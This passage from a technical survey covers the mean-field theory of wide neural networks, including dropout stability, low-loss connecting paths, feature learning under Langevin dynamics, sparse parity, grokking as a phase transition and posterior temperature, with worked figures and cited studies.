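Keep a random set $A$ of $M$ neurons out of $N$, and average their outputs with weight $1/M$ instead of $1/N$. For each input, the result is a sample mean, which equals the full network's output on average. The standard formula for sampling without replacement gives

$$\mathbb E_A[R_M]=R_N+\Bigl(\frac1M-\frac1N\Bigr)\,\mathbb E[s^2(x)],$$

where $R_M$ is the risk of the reduced network and $s^2(x)$ is the variance of the individual neurons' outputs at input $x$. In the linear network with $\lambda=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and 1,000 neurons, $s^2$ averages about 1. Removing half of the neurons adds 0.001 to the risk of 0.0083, and removing 90% adds 0.009, which roughly doubles it.

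This identity requires only bounded outputs and the prefactor $1/N$. It holds however the network was trained, even if the neurons are not independent and do not follow a Gibbs measure. With the prefactor $1/\sqrt N$, removing half of the neurons would change the output by order $s$ at any width. Passing the test is therefore good evidence for the mean-field scaling but hardly any evidence for equilibrium.

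Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove a bound for ordinary SGD, with fresh examples and no added noise. The name refers to dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. Their theorem covers any subset chosen without looking at the trained weights, such as the first $M$ neurons. Such a subset is as good as a random one, because the neurons start as independent draws from one distribution and the update treats them all alike. With probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, the risk changes by at most

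$$Ke^{KT^3}\Bigl[\frac{\sqrt{\log M}+z}{\sqrt M}+\sqrt\eta\,\bigl(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\bigr)\Bigr]$$

at every step up to time $T$. The first term depends on how many neurons remain and not on how many there were, so 100 neurons out of a million serve as well as 100 out of a thousand. The proof shows that the full network and the reduced one both stay close to the same ideal, independent neurons. The prefactor grows very fast with $T$, although in their experiments $T=1$ was enough for an error below 16% on CIFAR-10.

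A second theorem covers deeper networks with fixed first and last layers. It requires the number of neurons kept in each layer to be large compared with the dimensions of the input, the output and the individual neurons' features.

Shevchenko and Mondelli trained all layers of ReLU networks and then removed the second half of the neurons in each hidden layer. At a width of 3,200, the error of a two-layer network on handwritten digits (MNIST) rose from under 2% to about 3%. For a three-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images using features from a pretrained network, it rose from under 14% to under 16%. At a width of 12,800, the error rose by 0.35 percentage points for the two-layer network but by 3.6 points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10.

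### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two trained networks can both have low risk while networks on the straight line between them have high risk. For example, with neurons $uwx$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, a wide network at equilibrium has slope 0.94, and $u$ and $w$ each have mean zero. Averaging the parameters of two such networks from independent runs, neuron by neuron, gives a slope of only 0.47, because the cross terms between the networks in the product of the averaged $u$ and $w$ vanish on average. The risk rises from 0.004 at the endpoints to 0.28 at the midpoint.

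A bent path avoids this problem if each network still works with half of its neurons. Shevchenko and Mondelli adapt a construction by Kuditipudi and colleagues, with seven straight segments. Since their theorem allows any half to be dropped, five are enough:

1. Double the output weights in the first half of network 1 and shrink those in the second half to zero.
2. Move the input weights of the second half to their values in network 2.
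3. Shrink the output weights in the first half to zero, and raise those in the second half to twice their values in network 2.
4. Move the input weights of the first half to their values in network 2.
5. Set all output weights to their values in network 2.

Steps 2 and 4 do not change the output, because the neurons that move have zero output weight. The other steps change only output weights. The network's output is linear in these weights, so the squared error is convex along each segment and is largest at one of the ends. Each end is either a full network or one of the halves, and the dropout bound limits the risk of each half. The risk along the whole path therefore exceeds that of the worse full network by at most a term of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ plus the step-size term.

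The two networks may differ in training data, training time and initial distribution. In one test at width 3,200, Shevchenko and Mondelli drew one network's initial weights from a distribution with two peaks and the other's from a distribution with one peak. The error along the path between the trained networks stayed roughly constant.

Huang and Deng describe Nguyen's result that, for sufficiently overparameterised deep networks with piecewise linear activations, the parameters with training loss below any given level form a single connected set. This result is stronger than the dropout argument in that it covers every low-loss network, not only those that SGD reaches, but the dropout argument gives an explicit path.

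### Forgetting the initial weights

In the test with one and two peaks, the trained weights still had different histograms, so no reordering of the neurons could turn one network into the other. Under noisy SGD with weight decay, such differences should eventually disappear. The convergence theorems for bounded, smooth neurons and a convex loss imply that every initial distribution with finite free energy leads to the same $\rho_*$. At large but finite width, the neurons of two runs are then samples from the same distribution.

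Reordering the neurons can bring two such samples close together, so that the straight line between the networks no longer passes through a region of high risk. This works well when each neuron has few parameters, because with $N$ neurons of $D$ parameters each, the typical distance between matched neurons shrinks only like $N^{-1/D}$ for $D>2$. With 100 parameters per neuron, this factor is still 0.87 for a million neurons. Most neurons then have no close counterpart in the other run, even though averages over the two networks agree.

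Without added noise, no general theorem guarantees that training removes the influence of the initial weights, and this influence persists in both the linear network without weight decay and the example of the two Gaussian clouds. With noise, removing it can still take time exponential in $\beta$, and if $G$ is not convex in $\rho$, different starting points can lead to different equilibria.

Runs can also agree without having reached $\rho_*$. For example, without noise, weight decay pulls all neurons of the linear network to the same point from any initialization. Networks can also compute the same function with different neuron distributions, so a test of whether the trained network still depends on its initialization has to compare these distributions as well as the predictions.

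### ReLU networks with few bends

At low temperature, the Gibbs formula also restricts the shape of the learned function. *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) studies networks with one-dimensional inputs and neurons $a\max(0,wx+b)$. Each neuron's output bends at $x=-b/w$, so a network with 1,000 neurons can have up to 1,000 bends, or knots. As the noise vanishes, the equilibrium network approaches a piecewise linear function with at most three knots between neighbouring training inputs.

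The number three comes from the shape of the neuron potential. Let $x_1<\dots<x_n$ be the training inputs and $e_i=y_i-\hat y(x_i)$ the remaining errors. A neuron with $w>0$ and a knot at $x$, between $x_j$ and $x_{j+1}$, is active only on the training inputs to the right of $x$. Its potential is

$$\Psi=\frac\lambda2\bigl[a^2-2q(x)\,aw+(1+x^2)\,w^2\bigr],\qquad q(x)=\frac1{\lambda n}\sum_{i>j}e_i\,(x_i-x).$$

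If the bracket were negative for some $a$ and $w$, scaling them up would lower $\Psi$ without limit, which cannot happen at the minimum of the regularised risk. So $p(x)=1+x^2-q(x)^2$ is nonnegative throughout the interval. As the temperature falls, neurons of nonzero size can remain only where $p(x)=0$.

Between two training inputs, $q$ is linear in $x$, so $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most two, and it cannot be zero everywhere. If $p$ is nonnegative on the interval, it can vanish at a single interior point or at the ends, but not at both an interior point and an end. Neurons with $w<0$ have their own polynomial with the same property. Together, the two polynomials allow at most two knots, or three if one is interior and the other two are at the ends.

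The full proof works at positive temperature, where the density of neurons with a knot at $x$ determines the curvature of $\hat y$ there. For fixed $\lambda$, the curvature away from the knots falls as $1/\beta$. Because the Gibbs measure may not exist for true ReLU neurons, Shevchenko and colleagues use smooth, bounded approximations, then gradually remove the smoothing and the bounds.

The order of the limits matters. First the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, then the training time goes to infinity, and finally the noise goes to zero. Shevchenko and colleagues say the same result seems hard to prove directly for noiseless training. They also leave open whether the limiting function is unique.

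The paper's example with two training points, $(-10,2)$ and $(10,2)$, shows that the solution may have more knots than the data require. The constant function 2 fits both points with no knot between them, but it requires neurons with a mean squared norm of at least 4. The V-shaped function $|x|/5$ also fits both points and requires only 0.8, so weight decay favours it. (The paper gives 0.4, an error that does not affect the conclusion.) The condition $p(x)=0$ gives the exact minimiser at zero noise, which has knots at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and a short flat piece between them.

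Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that these extra knots arise because weight decay also penalises the offsets $b$. Earlier analyses without weight decay found knots only at training inputs, or only as many knots as the data require.

In their experiments with 500 neurons, the learned function was smooth at a temperature of 0.005 and almost piecewise linear at 0.0001. The effective temperatures are half of these because their update has the factor-of-two mismatch described earlier. Without added noise, the learned function was piecewise linear. Networks with up to 5,000 neurons gave visually identical plots, and the function did not change with the starting point or the order of the data. These runs used no weight decay, so they had no Gibbs equilibrium and the theorem does not cover them, although ordinary SGD still produced the piecewise linear shape.

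### Idealised networks in interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it. Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that every such explanation compares the real network with a simpler one that people understand, so the field needs a stock of simple models. The mean-field limit provides simple models that predict the distribution of neurons. For example, *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) applies the cavity method to a two-layer network whose target depends on one direction of the input. The distribution of a neuron's many weights then depends on a single number, their overlap with that direction.

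Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), where this group works, gives a further reason in *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026). Every interpretation treats some of a network's structure as signal and the rest as noise, and statistical physics offers principled ways to separate them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, one that describes a network's final weights and hidden representations as well as its performance.

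Against a common objection, Vaintrob (2026) argues in *Generalization and infinite width* that independent neurons can carry out an algorithm that requires cooperation, because they are independent only once the state of the whole network is given. Under that state, different neurons can have different jobs, such as acting as the gates of a logical circuit, with many neurons sharing each job. In a two-layer network, $\rho_*$ serves as this state, because every neuron responds to the same remaining error.

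*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) addresses another objection, that real networks are not infinitely wide. It proves that every mean-field solution of low entropy (low complexity relative to the prior) has a counterpart of polynomial width that makes the same predictions. Vaintrob explains the idea with two operations. Copying every neuron many times and rescaling the weights widens a network without changing its function. Deleting neurons at random narrows it with a small error, as in the dropout argument. The theorem applies to Bayesian sampling, not SGD, and assumes bounded activations and binary inputs. The bounds are polynomial at any fixed depth but grow exponentially with depth, so they are only of theoretical interest for deep networks.

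The most serious difficulty is that real networks may lack the necessary redundancy. If ten neurons share a function, a random half of a wide layer has about a 0.1% chance of excluding all ten, but if only one neuron performs it, the chance is 50%. Vaintrob acknowledges that some circuits depend on one neuron or a few, citing examples from vision models, and expects them to need a separate theory.

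Neurons may also take part in several unrelated tasks at once, which researchers call superposition. In the comments on *Mean field sequence*, a reader asked whether the cavity method can work when a network has no spare neurons. Vaintrob replied that getting accurate outputs takes far fewer neurons than getting a full picture of the neurons' distribution, since the error for most inputs falls roughly like $\log N/\sqrt N$, but added that superposition in a narrow network substantially changes the mean-field equations.

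*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) develops a related theory and lists superposition and transformers, the architecture of language models, among the cases it does not yet cover. PIRAMID, PrincInt's research division, says the gap between theory and practice is large and uses infinite-width theory as an "intuition pump". It plans to add correlations between neurons, which are left out when neurons are treated as independent.

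Other researchers study the neurons of real networks directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for a well-known vision model whose neurons had seemed unintelligible. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), report that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Both claims are compatible with the mean-field picture, in which many neurons can share the same clear role. But if most roles belong to single neurons, studying neurons directly will work, and averaging over them will discard important information.

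Random removal can help distinguish these cases, because it does little damage where many neurons contribute to each function. The larger loss in Shevchenko and Mondelli's four-layer network is a reason not to assume such redundancy in deep networks. For now, the idealised models are best used to suggest mechanisms that researchers must then check in the real network.

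## Which features the Gibbs limit learns and how well it generalises

Without data, the neurons of a network under noisy SGD settle into a normal distribution $\rho_0$ with variance $1/(\beta\lambda)$ in each coordinate. With data, the self-consistent Gibbs measure is this distribution multiplied by an exponential factor:

$$\rho_*(\theta)\propto\rho_0(\theta)\,e^{\beta C(\theta)},\qquad C(\theta)=\mathbb E\bigl[(y-\hat y_{\rho_*}(x))\,\sigma_*(x;\theta)\bigr].$$

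$C(\theta)$ measures how well the output of a neuron at $\theta$ matches the network's remaining errors. At $\beta=50$, the ratio of the neuron density to $\rho_0$ is about 150 times as large where $C=0.1$ as where $C=0$. Neurons therefore accumulate at parameters that are useful for the task, which is how the Gibbs limit learns features. Up to a constant, the free energy $F(\rho)$ equals half the risk plus $\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\rho_0)$, and the second term penalises this departure from $\rho_0$.

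A lazy network cannot adapt in this way. Its prediction is a combination of $n$ functions $K(x_i,\cdot)$, one for each training input, and these functions do not depend on the labels.

### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is the standard task for measuring this disadvantage. Each of the $d$ inputs is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ at random, and the label is the sign of the product of $k$ particular inputs. The learner has no prior information about which $k$ inputs matter, and no smaller group of them helps predict the label. For $k=2$ this is the XOR problem.

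Kernels need many examples to learn a parity because there are $\binom dk$ possible parities, and any two of them are uncorrelated. The mean squares of their projections onto the span of the kernel's $n$ functions add up to at most $n$, so on average over the parities, a kernel can reproduce at most a fraction $n/\binom dk$ of the target. For $d=100$ and $k=4$ there are 3,921,225 parities, so with 100,000 examples, at least 97% of the mean squared error remains on average. The required sample size grows like $d^k$.

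Suzuki, Wu and colleagues prove in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2023) that noisy gradient descent in the mean-field scaling needs far fewer examples. They use bounded tanh neurons and the logistic loss, and they shrink the weight decay along with the temperature so that $\rho_0$ stays fixed. Up to logarithms, the classification error is at most of order $k^2d/n$. Once $n$ exceeds order $k^6d^2$, the network makes no errors with probability close to one. In both bounds, the exponent of $d$ does not depend on $k$. For $d=100$ and $k=4$, ignoring constants and logarithms, $k^2d$ is 1,600 and $d^k$ is 100 million. The reduction is much smaller for perfect classification, where $k^6d^2$ is about 41 million.

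Suzuki and colleagues prove this by measuring how far the neurons must move from $\rho_0$. They build a network from groups of neurons that detect how many of the $k$ relevant inputs are positive. Because the inputs have size $1/\sqrt d$, these neurons need weights of order $\sqrt d$ on the relevant coordinates. Shifting a normal distribution by a distance $r$ gives a relative entropy proportional to $r^2$, which here is of order $kd$ up to logarithms. Networks within relative entropy $M$ of a reference distribution can match random labels on $n$ examples only to a degree of order $\sqrt{M/n}$, so a sample much larger than $M$ is enough to distinguish a real pattern from chance. A finer version of the argument improves the error from order $\sqrt{M/n}$ to order $M/n$.

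The guarantee requires a width and a number of steps that are exponential in $d$, even though Suzuki and colleagues lower the temperature in stages to reduce the computation. With the logistic loss, the data part of the neuron potential is at most proportional to the loss. If the temperature is halved only after the loss has fallen proportionally, the ratio of loss to temperature stays bounded, and the log-Sobolev constant does not deteriorate as the temperature falls. But the bound on that ratio is of order $d$, and the log-Sobolev constant depends on it exponentially.

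Someone who knew that the target was a parity could test all 3.9 million candidates. A wrong candidate agrees with 40 random labels with probability $2^{-40}$, so 40 examples would almost certainly identify the right one. The theorem's advantage over kernels is therefore only in the number of examples. Suzuki and colleagues list a method by Barak and colleagues that needs less computation but more examples. It needs only a constant width and about $d/\epsilon^2$ steps for an error of $\epsilon$, but its sample size grows like $d^{k+1}$.

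In practice the width can be much smaller than the theorem requires. Suzuki and colleagues trained networks of 2,000 neurons on XOR for 10,000 steps, with input dimension $d$ up to 150 and sample size $n$ up to 2,000. Test accuracy rose above chance at a sample size proportional to $d$ and became almost perfect at one proportional to $d^2$. The experiment is weaker evidence for an advantage over kernels, because for $k=2$ a kernel also needs a sample of order $d^2$.

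Structure in the inputs can reduce both the sample size and the width needed. Nitanda, in *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, finds that both improve for parity on inputs whose coordinates have different magnitudes, when the largest coordinates determine the label. Nitanda, Oko and Suzuki (2024), in *Improved Statistical and Computational Complexity of the Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, give guarantees for structured data and a lower bound on the error of kernel methods. For targets that depend on a few directions in the input, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtain a sample size that grows almost linearly with the effective dimension.

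### Neurons that find the hidden directions

The parity theorem bounds the error without saying where the neurons go. Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, answer this for standard normal inputs and targets of the form

$$f_*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^M a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j^*,x\rangle),\qquad a_j>0,\quad \sum_j a_j=1,$$

with $M$ hidden directions $w_j^*$ of length one. Each neuron computes $\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with the same function $\sigma$, and its weight vector $w$ moves on the unit sphere. At low temperature and with enough data, the neurons of $\rho_*$ gather in $M$ clusters around the hidden directions, and the share of neurons in cluster $j$ is close to $a_j$. At high temperature they remain spread over the sphere.

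For a single hidden direction $w^*$, one inequality explains the clustering. Let $b_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(Z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(Z)]$, where $Z$ is standard normal and $\mathrm{He}_k$ is the $k$-th Hermite polynomial ($z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on). For every $k\ge1$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat y_\rho(x)-f_*(x))^2\bigr]\ge\frac{b_k^2}{k!}\Bigl(1-\int\langle w,w^*\rangle^k\,\rho(dw)\Bigr)^2 .$$

A small error therefore forces the average of $\langle w,w^*\rangle^k$ to be close to one whenever $b_k\neq0$. For example, if $b_1^2=\frac12$ and the mean squared error is 0.0002, the average cosine between a neuron and the hidden direction is at least 0.98. The smallest $k$ with $b_k\neq0$ is called the information exponent. The neurons gather at $w^*$ if this exponent is odd, but if it is even, the theorem shows only that they gather at $w^*$ up to sign.

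Clustering improves estimation because the functions to be estimated then lie close to a space of low dimension. When every neuron is near a hidden direction $w_j^*$, the network is close to a linear combination of the functions $\sigma(\langle w_j^*,x\rangle)$ and their first derivatives with respect to $w_j^*$. These functions span at most $M(d+1)$ dimensions, or 303 for $M=3$ and $d=100$. Shang and colleagues obtain a mean squared error of order $Md/n$, up to logarithms and constants that depend on $M$ and on how well separated the directions are. For one hidden direction and noisy labels, they cite a lower bound of order $d^k/n$ for a class of fixed-kernel methods. With $M=1$, $d=100$, $k=3$ and a million examples, the two rates are 0.0001 and 1, ignoring constants.

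They define the learned features as the leading eigenfunctions of the kernel $\int\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle w,x'\rangle)\,\rho_*(dw)$. For a network that has recovered the hidden directions, they prove that the difference between this kernel and the initial one does not vanish as the sample grows.

The clustering depends on how well the network matches the target. Suppose $\sigma$ is odd and the target is $\frac12\sigma(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$. Then a network can fit the target exactly with half of its neurons at $w^*$ and the other half spread evenly over the sphere, where their outputs cancel. The entropy term does not pull the second half together. Shang and colleagues exclude such targets by requiring the $a_j$ to add up to one, and they give an example in which a mismatched $\sigma$ prevents the network from learning the target at all. They expect trainable output weights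 and offsets to remove this restriction.

In this problem, the noise serves to guarantee that training reaches $\rho_*$. It is not what makes the features good, since the statistical bounds also hold at zero temperature. The best statistical rate comes at a temperature of order $1/n$, where the guaranteed training time is exponential in the number of examples $n$.

### The Bayesian reading

The joint Gibbs measure has the form of a Bayesian posterior, a prior distribution over parameters multiplied by the likelihood of the data. On a training set of $n$ examples,

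$$\mu_N\propto\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\beta N}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^n\bigl(y_j-\hat y(x_j)\bigr)^2\Bigr)\prod_{i=1}^N\rho_0(\theta_i).$$

The product is a prior under which the neurons are independent. If the labels have normal errors of variance $s^2$, the ordinary posterior has $1/2s^2$ in front of the sum. With $\beta=n/s^2$, the joint Gibbs measure has $N/2s^2$ instead, as if every example occurred $N$ times. Statisticians call a posterior with a rescaled data term "tempered".

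Whether the neurons learn depends on the factor $N$. The posterior means below are for the linear network with a target slope of 1, a prior variance of 1 for each neuron, $s^2=1$, $n=100$, $N=10{,}000$, and squared inputs that average 1.

| Prefactor of the sum | Data term | Network's slope | One neuron's parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/N$ | ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| $1/\sqrt N$ | ordinary | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
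| $1/N$ | times $N$ | 0.990 | 0.990 |

In the first row, the prior keeps the average of 10,000 neurons so close to zero that 100 examples cannot move it. In the second row, the network fits the data, but the distribution of each neuron stays close to the prior. As $N\to\infty$, the output of such a network becomes a Gaussian process by the central limit theorem, meaning that its values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The posterior mean is then kernel regression with a fixed kernel. The individual neurons change appreciably only in the third row.

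$\rho_*$ is the law of one neuron under the tempered posterior of a very wide network. It describes how the neurons of one network differ from each other, and at fixed $\beta$ its spread does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. Shang and colleagues suggest reading $\rho_*$ as a posterior for the hidden directions, but this needs some care because such a posterior would describe uncertainty about each direction.

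### Why features can appear abruptly

Since $\rho_*$ is unique, one might expect it to change gradually with the temperature. In high dimensions the change can nevertheless be very sharp, as a model with two kinds of neurons shows. Blank neurons output zero. Specialised neurons output the target itself, which has mean square one, but they occupy only a fraction of about $e^{-d}$ of the prior. If a share $p$ of the neurons is specialised, the remaining error is $1-p$ times the target, and the Gibbs formula gives

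$$\log\frac p{1-p}=\beta(1-p)-d .$$

The left side rises with $p$ and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution.

| $\beta/d$ | Specialised, $d=10$ | Specialised, $d=100$ | Limit $d\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | under $10^{-19}$% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.5% | 0.0045% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 21.1% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 36.9% | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At $d=100$, the share grows by a factor of about 2,400 between $\beta/d=0.9$ and $1.1$. In a fixed landscape, practically all the neurons would switch at $\beta=d$. Here, each neuron that specialises reduces the error, which leaves less for other neurons to reduce by specialising. Specialised and unspecialised neurons therefore coexist over a wide range of temperatures. Similarly, when vapour condenses in a closed container, the pressure falls as droplets form, and liquid and vapour remain in balance.

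Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, find this mixed phase in two less artificial problems. Grokking, first observed on small arithmetic tasks, is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. They study the equilibrium of Langevin training rather than its course over time, and examine how that equilibrium changes with the noise, the sample size or the width.

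The first target is a linear function of one hidden direction plus a small cubic correction. Before the transition, a neuron's overlap with this direction is normally distributed around zero. Just after it, a small share of the neurons have an overlap close to $1$ or $-1$. The first experiments used 200 networks with 700 neurons each, trained on 3,000 examples with 150 inputs. When the experiments were repeated at larger sizes, the measured distributions approached the predicted ones and the transition became sharper.

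A Gaussian process would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, roughly the number of independent cubic polynomials in 150 variables. The trained networks began to learn it with 3,000, apparently because they had already found the direction from the linear part, which is easier to learn. Rubin and colleagues say that proving this reduction in sample size requires further work.

The second problem is addition modulo a prime $P$. The network receives two numbers below $P$ and must output the remainder of their sum. Its neurons square their inputs, and the solution consists of weights that vary periodically with the number. Let $\Phi$ be the squared amplitude of one frequency in a neuron's weights, and let $c$ be the remaining error as a fraction of the target. Up to a constant factor, the exponent in the neuron's Gibbs law is

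$$-P\Bigl[\Phi-u\,c^2\Phi^2+\frac\gamma3\Phi^3\Bigr],\qquad u\propto\frac1{s^4},$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance. The last term is an extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues chose to keep the calculation tractable. For small $\Phi$ the first term dominates, so a neuron gains nothing from acquiring a little of the right frequency. As the noise falls, a second well forms at a distance from zero, and neurons appear there when it becomes as deep as the first.

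For $P=401$, the mixed phase extends from $s^2\approx0.227$ down to $0.175$, and the error falls by 30% over this range. As a rough check, the wells stay nearly level only if $c^2/s^4$ stays nearly constant, so $c$ should fall in proportion to $s^2$, or by about 23%.

These figures come from solving the equations, not from training networks, although the predicted periodic weights agree with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. The calculation uses all $P^2$ pairs of numbers, which leaves none for testing. It therefore predicts the noise level at which the useful features appear, but not the fraction of the data a network needs to generalise. It also does not describe the delay in training time that gave grokking its name. Rubin and colleagues report that the same features form in networks trained on limited data, where training and test errors differ.

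### Where the basic theory falls short

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) compares a theory of this type with trained networks over a range of sample sizes and noise levels. The theory starts from the posterior of a finite-width network and replaces the influence of the other neurons on each neuron with its average. The resulting equations have the same self-consistent structure as the one for $\rho_*$, but they are approximate at finite width.

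The main test is parity of 4 out of 35 inputs, with 512 ReLU neurons. With too few examples or too much noise, the network learns nothing. As the number of examples grows or the noise falls, its output abruptly begins to correlate with the target. In one series of experiments, this transition lies between 100 and 1,000 examples. A kernel with 1,000 examples could reproduce at most 2% of an average parity, because there are 52,360 possible ones. The theory predicts roughly where the transition occurs, but the error of real networks then drops quickly, while the predicted error falls slowly.

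The weights of a trained network suggest a reason. Only 9 of the 512 neurons were strongly correlated with the target, and these had large weights on the four relevant inputs. A neuron that starts slightly better aligned receives larger updates and improves, which leaves less error for the others to correct. Replacing the other neurons by their average is accurate when many of them contribute to the fit, but nine are too few.

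Göring and colleagues correct the theory by giving each input its own prior variance, which adjusts to the weights that the neurons place on that input. The prior then penalises weights less on inputs that the neurons already use and more on the rest. The corrected theory matches the measured errors closely. For a given small initial preference for the relevant inputs, it also removes a factor of $\sqrt d$ from the critical noise variance, or about 6 for $d=35$. The networks themselves have no such adjustable prior, so the close match supports the proposed mechanism, but the theory does not derive it from the posterior that the networks sample. In the same experiments, moderate noise reduced the number of examples that the networks needed, so the lowest temperature was not always the best.

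### Which temperature generalises best

The parity theorem contains a trade-off of this kind. Its bound on the classification error is of order $k^2\beta/n$, but it applies only when $\beta$ exceeds a multiple of $kd$, up to logarithms. When $\beta$ is smaller, the temperature is higher and the entropy term may keep the neurons from learning the parity. Raising $\beta$ past the threshold lets the neurons fit chance patterns in the sample and weakens the bound. Shang and colleagues find no such penalty at low temperature, but their networks have too little capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

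For practical networks, the natural reference point is the temperature of the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which is $1/n$ when the loss is an average over $n$ examples. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that this temperature gave worse predictions than SGD on standard image and text tasks, and that much colder posteriors did better. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled posteriors more accurately in 2021 and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. Multiplying the data term by $N$ also cools the posterior. In the mean-field scaling, the neurons cannot learn without this factor, but the networks in these experiments did not use that scaling.

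Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, extend such measurements to a three-layer network with 1,006,110 parameters. Their sampler estimates the variance of the minibatch noise and adds only the Gaussian noise still needed to reach the desired temperature. It also gives each parameter a fictitious mass, which keeps the minibatch noise a small part of the total. On a network with 11,160 parameters, average losses and weight norms agreed to about 2% with those from an exact method, which computes every gradient on the whole training set. The exact method was more efficient at this size, but on the largest network it barely moved from its starting point.

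The task was to assign strings of 100 signs to ten classes. Each string was a copy of its class's reference string with 35.5% of the signs flipped on average, so about a tenth of the strings ended up closer to the wrong reference. No classifier can be expected to do much better than 10% error. The results depended strongly on the temperature $T$:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Sampling at $T=10^{-7}$ | about 17% |
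| Sampling between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ | about 11.3% |
| Adam with early stopping | 11.2% |

At $T=10^{-7}$ the training error was only 1.4%, so the network had memorised many of the misleading examples. Near $2\times10^{-7}$ the average loss jumped and the test error dropped, and at temperatures well above $10^{-6}$ the test error rose again. Adam, a common variant of SGD, reached almost the same optimum but then overfitted unless a separate validation set was used to decide when to stop. Sampling at an intermediate temperature stayed near the optimum without a validation set.

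The training set had about 5.03 million examples, five per parameter, so the Bayesian temperature $1/n$ is $1.99\times10^{-7}$, almost exactly where the jump occurs. This could be a coincidence, but the best results came from temperatures between one and five times that of the posterior, and colder sampling gave worse results, contrary to what Wenzel and colleagues found.

Zambon and colleagues also used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with each picture reduced to 100 signs. The test error stayed near 20% at every temperature from $5\times10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$, while Adam reached a similar minimum error and then overfitted. With at most 60,000 training pictures, these temperatures are at least 30 times lower than the posterior's, yet sampling at them did not cause overfitting. The best temperature relative to $1/n$ therefore seems to depend on the data and on the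 strength of the weight decay, which was a hundred times larger in this test.
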